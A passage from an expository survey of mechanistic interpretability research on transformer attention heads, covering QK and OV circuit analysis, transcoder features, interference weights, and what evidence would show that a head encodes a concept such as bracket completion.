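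Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, had already found similar heads in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to judge whether it was valid. Some heads, which they call consistency heads, attend strongly between the digits of the two results when the digits match, while others do so when the digits differ.

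If these heads only compare digits, the models should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". They mostly did, even though all four could give the right sum when asked for it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both the wrong solution and its corrected version correctly in only 12% of such pairs, versus about 60% when only one of the two numbers was wrong. When Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with outputs from a prompt where the numbers disagreed, the models detected many more of the repeated errors. The heads therefore affect the verdict, but they seem to check only whether the digits match, so calling them "error detectors" would overstate what they do.

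### The sign of the QK eigenvalues

Kamath and colleagues also found some evidence of the comparison in the weights alone. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads.

If the destination and the source hold the same vector x, the score is xᵀ · W_QK · x. Averaged over all unit vectors x, this score equals the sum of the eigenvalues of W_QK divided by the number of dimensions. A head whose eigenvalues have a positive sum therefore tends to give high scores to positions with the same content as the destination, and a head with a negative sum tends to give them low scores. "Yellow" and "banana" have different vectors, so this argument applies to them only as far as those vectors overlap. However, interactions between pairs of different features in these heads also tend to have the same sign as the sum.

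This is probably the best example of a comparison visible without running the model. It is also very general, since a duplicate token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, should lean positive too, and the sign doesn't show whether a head compares colours, digits or names.

The sign doesn't determine where a head attends, either. Adhikari computed the OV copying score, an eigenvalue ratio, for QK matrices as well. In the one-layer model that picks out the unrepeated name, the two heads had ratios of −0.06 and −0.65. Adhikari describes the first head's attention as roughly neutral and the second's as inhibitory. But a head has to attend somewhere, so if every source has a negative score, it attends most to the sources with the least negative scores.

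One forum study tried to classify QK matrices more broadly using a different property, the singular values of W_QK, which measure the strengths of its separate directions. The study covered heads from Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models. It squared the values, rescaled them so that heads were comparable, and grouped heads whose values had similar distributions. The average distribution in each group closely fit a gamma curve, a standard bell-like or decaying shape, but the study didn't establish that heads in a group do similar things. Its classes also can't separate the two kinds of head in the banana example, because reversing the sign of a QK matrix doesn't change its singular values, just as with OV matrices.

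Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found that W_QK tends to be symmetric in models that see the text on both sides of a missing word. Two contents then score about the same whichever is the query. In models that predict the next token, W_QK is less symmetric, and a few coordinates on the source side have an unusually large influence on the scores. Saponati and colleagues derive both patterns from how each kind of training updates the weights. The patterns show how training affects QK circuits in general, but they don't identify the function of any one head.

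### Opposites

For some comparisons, researchers started from the OV circuit. After Gould and colleagues described successor heads, a forum study looked for antonym heads, which turn "hot" into "cold". It built each head's OV table for 108 words, made up of 54 pairs of opposites. A word passed if its opposite had the largest entry among the 108.

The best head in Pythia-1B passed for slightly more than 60% of the words. Some of the answers that failed were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" when the list had "quiet". Judging by plots of the tables, 11 of 13 models with up to three billion parameters had such a head. In the other two, the best heads promoted every word in the same category, including both synonyms and antonyms.

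Most of the antonym heads had large negative OV eigenvalues, which could explain how they produce opposites. For example, let "hot" be (1, 1) and "cold" be (1, −1), where the first coordinate stands for temperature in general and the second for warmth. A matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1 can keep the first coordinate and reverse the second, which turns each word into the other. A head that reversed both coordinates would suppress "hot" instead of promoting "cold", so negative eigenvalues alone don't distinguish an antonym head from a copy suppression head. The study's attempt to confirm the explanation by manipulating the reversed directions was inconclusive.

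A head that wrote "cold" every time it attended to "hot" would harm the model's predictions in most sentences about hot things. The OV table doesn't show what prevents this. The study ran four models on lists of opposites, and in two of them, ablating the head with the best OV score did the most damage. But every second word in such a list should be an opposite, so this test doesn't show what keeps the head from writing opposites in other text.

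Kamath and colleagues studied what makes heads attend when Claude 3.5 Haiku produces an antonym. Given *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the model continues with "grand". A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Their QK circuits increase attention when the query contains features for "opposite" and the key contains features for adjectives.

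When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, the model became much less likely to say "grand" and instead began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. The OV circuit can reverse a meaning, and the signal to reverse it comes from the query. Since the model still predicted words related to "petit", other parts of it evidently still carry the meaning "small" to the end of the prompt.

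### The odd one out

Another head in the same model compares places. Luger and colleagues first noticed that the tokens it attended from and to were mostly places, with some people and teams. Its attention was otherwise puzzling. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is best known for.

This suggested that the head attends less to things that belong together. Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that listed five cities and then said they "are all cities in" a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. They call this behavior same-set suppression.

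They then looked for the comparison in the head's queries and keys. They recorded the query for each country in a short phrase and the key for each city in another, and subtracted the average query and the average key. Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones, gave these averages:

| | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
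| Country's query and keys of other cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, a country resembles its own cities. The query and key weights reverse this similarity, so a city that belongs to the country gets a lower attention score, while a foreign city's score hardly changes. The head therefore picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the other four.

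Subtracting the averages removes whatever all countries or all cities have in common, so the similarities explain why the head prefers one city to another but not why it attends to cities at all. The similarities also don't come from weights alone, since Luger and colleagues had to run the model to get the queries and keys. The researchers found many examples in ordinary text that the rule doesn't clearly fit, including some unrelated to places, and they think it describes only part of what the head does.

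### Competition between sources

The attention a source receives also depends on the other sources, as in the example with "red" and "blue", and this can hide suppression entirely. Suppose a city scores 3 if it is foreign and −1 if it is local, meaning that it belongs to the country in the query. With one foreign city and four local ones, the foreign city receives about 93% of the attention and each local city less than 2%. If we replace the foreign city with a fifth local one, each city receives 20%. The head now attends entirely to cities that it supposedly suppresses, although neither the weights nor the score of any local city has changed. In a real text, the first token would probably receive some of that attention.

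Competition can also be useful. The two-head toy model that identified pairs of numbers relied on it to follow rules such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads in large models do the same, because they have analyzed only one source and one destination at a time, and such a rule only shows up when several sources compete.

### Distance

Rotary position encoding, which makes scores depend on distance in many current models, splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes the resulting QK circuit as

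**W_QK(τ) = W_Qᵀ · R(τ) · W_K**

where τ is the distance between the positions and R(τ) is the rotation. There is a different matrix for each distance, and the plain product W_Qᵀ · W_K is correct only at distance zero.

For example, suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. If this pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per token, their dot product at a distance of τ tokens is cos τ. It is 1 at distance zero and −0.99 at distance three, where the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. If the pair rotates by a thousandth of a radian per token, the dot product is still 0.96 at a distance of 300 tokens.

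The problem is therefore less serious for heads that rely on slow rotations. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that the slowest-rotating pairs account for most of the size of the queries and keys in Gemma 7B, and suggests that the model uses these pairs to match meanings. The two first-layer heads that stood out for using fast rotations attended by position. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, reports a strong correspondence between the rotations a head uses and whether it responds to position or content. Limiting which rotations the heads could use also changed how well models performed on tasks that required responding to position or to content.

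A single head can combine both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a query component, in a small four-layer model, that matters at almost every token. Paired with one key component, it raises attention to the last few tokens. Paired with another, which is active on punctuation and line breaks, it has its strongest effect at longer distances and helps several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Someone who ignored distance would see that both pairs are strong but miss that they work over different ranges.

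Franco and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, it is still possible to construct a single QK matrix for each head that gives the right scores with rotary encoding. This makes methods such as SVD much easier to apply. But the same two contents can still score differently at different distances, so the calculation must also depend on their positions. Franco and colleagues also still evaluate the softmax on each text.

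Older models such as GPT-2 add position vectors to the token embeddings instead, so position is part of the head's input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) used this to predict first-layer attention from separate terms for tokens and positions, and checked the predictions on real text. One head attended to the nearest tokens, as its position term predicted, but another attended mostly to the current token, which its position term did not predict. The second head's scores for identical tokens ranged up to 100, while its position scores varied only between about −40 and 0, so the token term dominated. The weights contained the numbers needed to predict this, but the prediction had relied on the position term.

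### What is at each position

An attention score depends on what the two positions contain, and the QK weights don't show which contents occur. The weights alone also don't show whether a pair of components raises or lowers the score. If the two have a positive interaction in the weights but their activations usually have opposite signs, the pair usually lowers the score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore measures interaction using the weights and one statistic from data, the usual sign of each component's activation.

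Strong weights may also go unused in a given text. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) used only the weights to pick the five strongest pairs of query and key components in each of 144 heads, then tried each pair on three prompts, for a total of 2,160 tests. The clearest response came from a pair in head 9.3 on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". Removing the query component shifted the head's attention sharply to the first token. The pair mattered on that prompt, but one result selected for its clarity is little evidence of how many other strong pairs had any effect.

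Lee and colleagues start from data instead. To find where a head compares a particular property, they pair each query with a key that has the same value of the property and with another that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. They then calculate

**ΔC = average of q · kᵀ for matches − average of q · kᵀ for non-matches**

The other properties cancel out, and SVD of ΔC gives the directions along which the head compares the chosen property. In small attention heads trained on two known properties, swapping two keys' components along these directions moved all the attention from one source to the other. The method could separate the two properties only when the head had enough dimensions for both. Otherwise they shared dimensions, and no part of the QK matrix belonged to just one of them. The method also requires choosing in advance which property to test.

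Breaking a QK circuit into simple matches may not work in general. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild a head's attention from units that each compare one direction in the query with one direction in the key. They couldn't reproduce the patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of active units, and nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand units for induction. They suspect the units were too simple, although a problem with training could also explain the result.

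Earlier heads add another difficulty, because they can put content unrelated to a token at that token's position. Luger and colleagues found an example when they returned to a text that had puzzled them, which is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Ivory Coast once. From "Ivory", the same-set head gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The largest contribution to this score came from a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and a feature for Zambia in the key. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This fits the rule that the head avoids content from the same country, but the rule doesn't explain why replacing Ivory Coast with a typical third country also removes most of the attention.

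The Zambia feature came from an earlier head, which attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. That head's OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the same-set head's keys read. Multiplying the two heads' weights could show that the same-set head can read what the earlier head writes, but not that the information about Zambia would be stored at "a" in this text.

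## Reading weights through learned features instead of tokens

In the text about Zambia, an earlier head had stored information about the country at the word "a", and the same-set head read it from there. An OV table of tokens can't represent this because its column for "a" describes only the word, but a table with a column for a "Zambia" feature could. Features should also suit the middle of a deep model better than tokens. Researchers have tried to fill in such tables from weights, and their attempts show how much of the analysis is still possible without running the model.

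### Transcoders

MLP layers are an obstacle because path expansion stops at the first one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature that an MLP layer computes. An experiment on one text might show that an earlier feature for Polish surnames helps activate it. But the effect of one input to an MLP layer depends on all the others, so we still wouldn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would have this effect in another text.

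They replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to produce the same output from the same input x:

**z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), output = W_dec · z + b_dec**

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, plus a penalty on the size of z that keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what activates it. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the residual stream. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random sparse autoencoder features.

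Because the residual stream only adds things up, an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j at the same position by

**z_i · (d_i · e_j)**

where d_i is the decoder vector of i and e_j is the encoder vector of j. The activation z_i depends on the text, but the dot product does not. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 3 to the input of feature j when its activation is 6, and 1 when its activation is 2. Feature j becomes active only if its inputs and bias together exceed zero, so a positive dot product doesn't guarantee that i will activate j.

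The same calculation, with token embeddings in place of decoder vectors, shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could infer that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish, before looking at any text.

### Paths through a head

This clean split between activation and weight holds within a position, but not between positions. Source s contributes to feature j at destination d through head h by

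**A_h(d,s) · (e_j · W_OV,h · r(s))**

Both the attention A_h(d,s) and the source contents r(s) depend on the text. If we write r(s) as a sum of features, feature i contributes A_h(d,s) · z_i · (e_j · W_OV,h · d_i) to feature j. The factor in parentheses doesn't depend on the text, and calculating it for every pair of features gives an OV table with features in place of tokens. The attention is still a separate factor, as it was when Kamath and colleagues calculated each head's share of an edge.

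Features describe what a head could move better than tokens do, but they don't show where it attends. QK attribution uses features to explain attention, but it needs the features' activations on a particular text.

Ameisen and colleagues left attention heads out of their global weights, which connect features in the same way for every prompt. They note that one could calculate such weights for every head, but they would be useful only with a way to understand where the heads attend. These weights would also miss information that passes through several heads in turn.

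### Connections that the model never uses

Even within a position, many of the fixed weights are misleading. A space with 256 dimensions has at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents thousands of features in it, most of them must overlap, so their dot products are seldom exactly zero. As a result, some features will have connections in the weights that serve no purpose in the model, which researchers call interference weights.

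Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, produced interference weights in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then has to recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so any connection between two different features is interference. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights, which connect each feature to itself, were again clearly positive, but the interference weights had no relation to those in the first network.

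In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. Another version had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because two features that never occur together can overlap without causing errors in training. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

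Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their 18-layer language model. One feature makes the model name a game, but many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. They also examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in that text. They caution that some of these weights might matter on other text.

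An unused weight still describes the model correctly, because the connection would have its effect if something activated both features. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

### Correcting the weights with co-activation

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

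**TWERA = V · E[z_i · z_j] / E[z_j]**

Here V is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, and E is an average over all tokens in a large sample of text.

Suppose that a "say a game name" feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 2 each time. The source features and numbers below are invented:

| Source feature | Fixed weight | Its activation on those 10 tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
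| "Board games" | 1 | 3 on eight of them, 0 on two | 2.4 |
| "Soil chemistry" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "English text" | 0.3 | 10 on all of them | 3 |
| "Name already given" | −5 | 0 | 0 |

For "board games", E[z_i · z_j] is 8 × 3 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.048 and E[z_j] is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02, so their ratio is 2.4. The correction removes "soil chemistry", which had the largest positive weight but is never active when the target is.

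The other two rows show weaknesses that Ameisen and colleagues report. "English text" ranks first despite its small weight because it is so active. In the real model, many extremely small weights also had high TWERA values, so the method does more than remove interference. "Name already given" suppresses the target completely, so the two are never active together and the correction deletes a connection that matters.

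Even so, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after the correction. One connection that remained came from a feature for the sport Ultimate frisbee.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried restricting the features while leaving the weights unchanged. They took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the weights between these features were easy to interpret. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 connected strongly to features for a sum that ends in 5. Here, too, they had to run the model to decide which weights to look at.

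### Interference in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in a transformer with one layer and four heads. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated every fixed weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including the heads' OV and QK tables. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights.

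One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The weight connects two tokens without any learned feature, so tables of tokens also contain interference.

The model adds several paths together to make its prediction. The direct path favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. If we had described the attention path by its top output token, as researchers often do with heads, we would have missed its contribution to the right answer.

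Turner and colleagues scored each weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For an entry w in an OV table that ends in logits, this is

**½ · w² · average of s² · p · (1 − p)**

where s is the attention that the head gives to the source token and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Take an entry of 4 at a position where the head gives the source 1% of its attention and the target has a probability of 0.1%. The product is about 0.0000008. For an entry of 1 with 50% of the attention and a probability of 20%, it is 0.02, or about 25,000 times as much. The size of an OV entry therefore says little about its importance unless we also know the attention pattern.

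For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, the average increase in the model's loss when they removed a weight. The largest weights were sometimes the helpful ones, as with a feature for Chinese text that connected most strongly to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and similar languages connected it to Arabic script, and these weights were ineffective or harmful. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, while moderately effective ones were mixed.

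The weights along one path can also be misleading when another path cancels their effect. For example, one feature activates on newlines in blocks of code. Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activates it, and strongly negative direct weights from spaces and other whitespace keep it from activating on those tokens too. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position information also reaches it through the heads' OV circuits, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two effects add up to a nearly constant amount, so the feature depends much less on position than its direct weights suggest.

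Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They think better units would help more than a better way to filter the weights.

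### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how many features one can describe without a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, works through the transcoder features of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B from the earliest layer to the last:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token, and note the tokens with unusually high scores.
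2. Find the earlier features with unusually strong fixed weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens alone, and keep the ones that activate the feature.

Steps 1 and 2 use only direct connections within a position, so WeightLens avoids the problem of attention by leaving out the heads. It described 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, it did worst in the middle layers, where many features depend on context.

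Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens's descriptions of about 250 features per layer of Gemma with those from two methods that show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active. A language model also judged the descriptions. Text that fitted a WeightLens description generally activated the feature more reliably than text that fitted the other descriptions. But the feature was also more likely to activate on text that the WeightLens description did not cover, so WeightLens finds real triggers but often misses others.

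A feature in the third layer of Gemma, counting from zero, shows how this happens. The token "receptor" activates it, and WeightLens correctly reports this. The feature also has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". This connection is correct, since on ordinary text the feature is active in Python code that draws graphs. But step 3 deletes "plots" because the feature needs more context than one token, so the word alone does not activate it.

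In another case the direct token weights were useless. A feature in layer 20 activates on forms of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". Golimblevskaia and colleagues call these tokens essentially random, and none of them activated the feature. The connections look like interference. Replacing tokens with features in step 2 worked better here, because the feature also has an extremely strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose own top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL".

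Where WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the descriptions based on activating texts were usually poor too. For these features, the researchers ran the model on text and calculated each head's contribution, taking its attention into account. One feature in layer 12 was active on a variety of things with no obvious pattern. By looking at which tokens the heads had moved information from, the researchers could see that the text had already mentioned these things or had marked them with words such as "the", "this" or "former". The direct weights could not have shown this, because it depends on what the heads attended to.

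### Splitting the model's own weights

A transcoder only approximates an MLP layer. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22%. Even a transcoder that reproduced the layer's output exactly might compute it differently, and then the weights between features would describe the transcoder rather than the model.

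Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own matrices. Cao and colleagues used such a method on the name movers of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies one to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. That method writes each matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write another, as in singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be at right angles and a matrix can have more parts than dimensions.

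A matrix can be split like this in countless ways, and the method uses text to choose among them. While it learns the parts, it also trains a second network to give each part an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. Removing a part where its importance is 0 should leave the model's output unchanged, no matter how many other unimportant parts are removed with it, and whether the removals are full or partial. Training tests random combinations of removals as well as combinations chosen to change the output the most. It also favors splits in which few parts are important at any one position.

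Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel. If one part adds 3 to a coordinate and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the coordinate by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which about 205 are important at an average position. With all the parts, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts whose importance was above 0.5, the loss was 3.02. The parts labelled unimportant were not always safe to remove. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combination to remove, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160.

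### What the parts show about attention

In this model, head 1 of layer 1 is the closest to a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But the query part behind this behaviour, which matters at almost every token, is spread across several heads, and so is the key part it pairs with. When the researchers removed this query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query part had no noticeable effect on attention to recent tokens.

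The heads' OV circuits mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. This suggests why several heads might attend to the same place. They may share a reason to attend but move different information, although the paper calls this evidence weak. Someone who compared only the OV circuits would have little reason to group these heads together.

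Another query part in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the three parts detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in a single head. The match is rather loose, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

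These two key parts have similar OV partners. When either was important, the same four value parts were the most likely to be important too, and a fifth was paired only with the "there" part. The two QK matches overlap in what they detect and seem to move much the same information. The researchers found these partners by counting how often the parts were important together in text, so the pairing doesn't come from the weights alone.

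The verb part also shows why the method needs importance values. It responds strongly to nearly every verb of this kind, including the "is" in "she is", but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier. Without such a word, the verb part has no matching key and hardly affects attention.

### How much data the methods still need

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* comes closest to finding new units without data. It approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices of mostly zeros, W ≈ A · B, so each unit reads from only a few coordinates and writes to only a few.

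The standard version uses a small amount of text to decide which errors matter. For example, suppose a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 2, and we can keep only one of these numbers. If a typical input is (0.1, 5), we should keep the 2, because dropping it would remove 10 from the output, while dropping the 3 would remove only 0.3. A second version uses no text and treats all directions as equally important, so it would keep the 3.

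Even in that version, the researchers rank the units for a task by running the model on examples of it. The few coordinates a unit reads also have no names, so someone still has to work out what the unit does.

The methods use data at different stages:

| Method | To find the units | To decide which weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Table of tokens | None | None |
| Transcoder features with TWERA | Text for training | Co-activation in text |
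| WeightLens | Text for training the transcoder | The model's response to single tokens |
| Parameter decomposition | Text for training | Importance at each position in a text |
| Sparse weight decomposition without calibration | None | Examples of a task |

The weight between two transcoder features is the same for every prompt. But the features are learned from activations, so a transcoder trained on other text could have different features and different weights between them. Strictly speaking, then, none of the methods with trained units analyzes the model's weights alone.

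Better training might produce clearer features and less interference, but interpreting the weights would still require some data. Which features occur together depends on the text as well as the model, so it cannot be determined from the weights alone, even with a better dictionary of features.

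## What it takes to show that a head encodes a concept

Even with well-chosen units for reading a head's weights, we still have to decide when we can say the head "encodes" or "knows" something. A 2026 forum post made such a claim about brackets, and its measurements are simple enough to show what the claim would require.

### A head that follows the latest bracket

The post's author trained a small transformer on texts by Nietzsche. The model reads one character at a time and has six layers with four heads each. One head in the last layer, B5H0, had an eigenvalue copying score of 0.615, while the next highest score was 0.35.

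The author then read individual entries in the head's OV table. The largest diagonal entry was for the quotation mark, which suggested the head might close quotations. But the author identified it as an induction head based on the head's attention on test sentences.

The entries for brackets also looked meaningful:

| | Effect on "(" | Effect on ")" |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to "(" | Raises it | Raises it by 0.556 |
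| Attending to ")" | Lowers it | Lowers it |

On hand-written prompts, the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not that bracket needed closing, even though the 0.556 suggests that the head closes brackets. In "A (B (C) D", it attended slightly more to the second bracket, which is already closed, than to the first, which is still open. The author concluded that the OV circuit already encodes bracket completion, but that this has no effect because the QK circuit never learned to find the right bracket.

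The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small model and a few prompts, and the post reports no ablation. The author calls it suggestive rather than conclusive. All four effects in the table also fit a weaker reading, in which the head predicts some bracket after "(" and no bracket after ")". To show that the head favours closing, we would need to know how much more it raises ")" than "(".

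The circuit may still have an effect. In text without nested brackets, the latest bracket shows whether one is open. If it is "(", one is open and the head raises ")", and if it is ")", none is open and the head lowers ")". The rule fails when brackets are nested, as in "(B (C)", where the latest bracket is ")" but one is still open. Prose seldom nests brackets, so the head could be useful in most places where brackets occur.

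A transformer can even predict nested brackets accurately with attention that ignores their structure. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets of several types. Most of the accurate models did not attend to the last bracket still open, even though that bracket determines which type can close next. Wen and colleagues also proved that a simplified two-layer model can predict perfectly with attention spread evenly over the text, as long as each matching pair of brackets cancels out. They warn that claims based on single heads or weight matrices "can be misleading".

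In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a working example of even attention. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, which made the remaining connections easier to trace. In one task, the model has to close a list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". One head has a query close to zero, so it attends almost equally to every token. Its value is high at open brackets, so its output is the average number of open brackets per token, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A later head writes "]]" only if this number is high enough. The first head's attention pattern doesn't show that the head counts brackets.

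The evidence here is much stronger than for B5H0. Across their tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, and badly when they ablated only the circuit. They also used their account to predict that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average over open brackets shrinks as the context grows. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

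### Five claims of increasing strength

Someone who says that a head "knows" bracket completion could mean any of the five claims in this table, listed from weakest to strongest. X and Y stand for any two tokens or features.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What the OV weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The head would write X if it attended to Y | The OV entry from Y to X, checked against what the model really stores at Y | Nearly all of the evidence |
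| Some input makes the head attend to Y | One text where it does | Nothing |
| The head attends to Y and writes X on ordinary text | Attention and outputs recorded on a broad sample | A prediction of what it writes when it attends to Y |
| Later parts of the model use what it writes | A change in predictions when researchers remove or replace this output, compared with a control | The size of the direct effect on the logits, once the attention is known |
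| This is most of what the head does | An ablation that keeps only this behaviour and preserves most of the head's effect on broad text | Hints of other jobs to look for |

For B5H0, the OV entry is good evidence of what the head would write, although a head in the last layer reads more than the characters alone. The prompts show that the head attends to brackets on some inputs. The post provides no evidence for the other three claims. The last of these is probably false, since most of the head's attention in the quotation tests was consistent with induction.

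The evidence for other heads varies in how many of the five claims it covers. There is evidence for all five in the case of copy suppression head 10.7. For many of the extra name-copying heads that Elhelo and Geva found from weights, nobody has shown that they copy names in ordinary text.

Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets standards for claims about circuits, uses a similar scale of five tiers, described on its page *Verdicts*. A claim based on an analysis of weights, without a test of behaviour, stays in the lowest tier, "Proposed". To move it to the second tier, researchers must show that ablating the component harms the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size. The third tier requires that the component can produce the behaviour with little help, that ablating it affects this behaviour much more than others, and that the result holds when some of the methods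 change. The site puts copy suppression in the third tier and the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small in the second.

These tiers follow a different order from the five claims, because the site doesn't require tests on varied text until the fourth tier. A head could therefore reach the third tier on one narrow task even if it rarely does the same thing elsewhere. The site also requires researchers to name their ablation method. It reports that the indirect-object circuit alone reproduced less than half of the behaviour when researchers ablated the rest of the model by resampling instead of mean ablation.

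### Harding's three criteria

The word "encodes" often implies more than a causal effect. It suggests that something in the model stands for a property of the text, and philosophers have tried to define when this is the case. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria:

- **Information:** The component's activations carry information about the property.
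- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding applies these criteria to the activations that a component produces across all the inputs of a task. Weights can't meet the information criterion in this sense, and the mathematics shows why. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

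**I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)**

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know h. An OV matrix is the same for every text. Knowing it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about whether this particular text has an open bracket, so it carries zero bits. Harding makes the same point about a single activation vector considered in isolation.

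An OV matrix can carry information about the training data, since a model trained on text that paired "(" with "]" would have learned different weights. This is probably the best argument that the bracket circuit "knows" something. The circuit may carry the information that ")" tends to follow "(" in the training text, but not whether a bracket is open in the current text.

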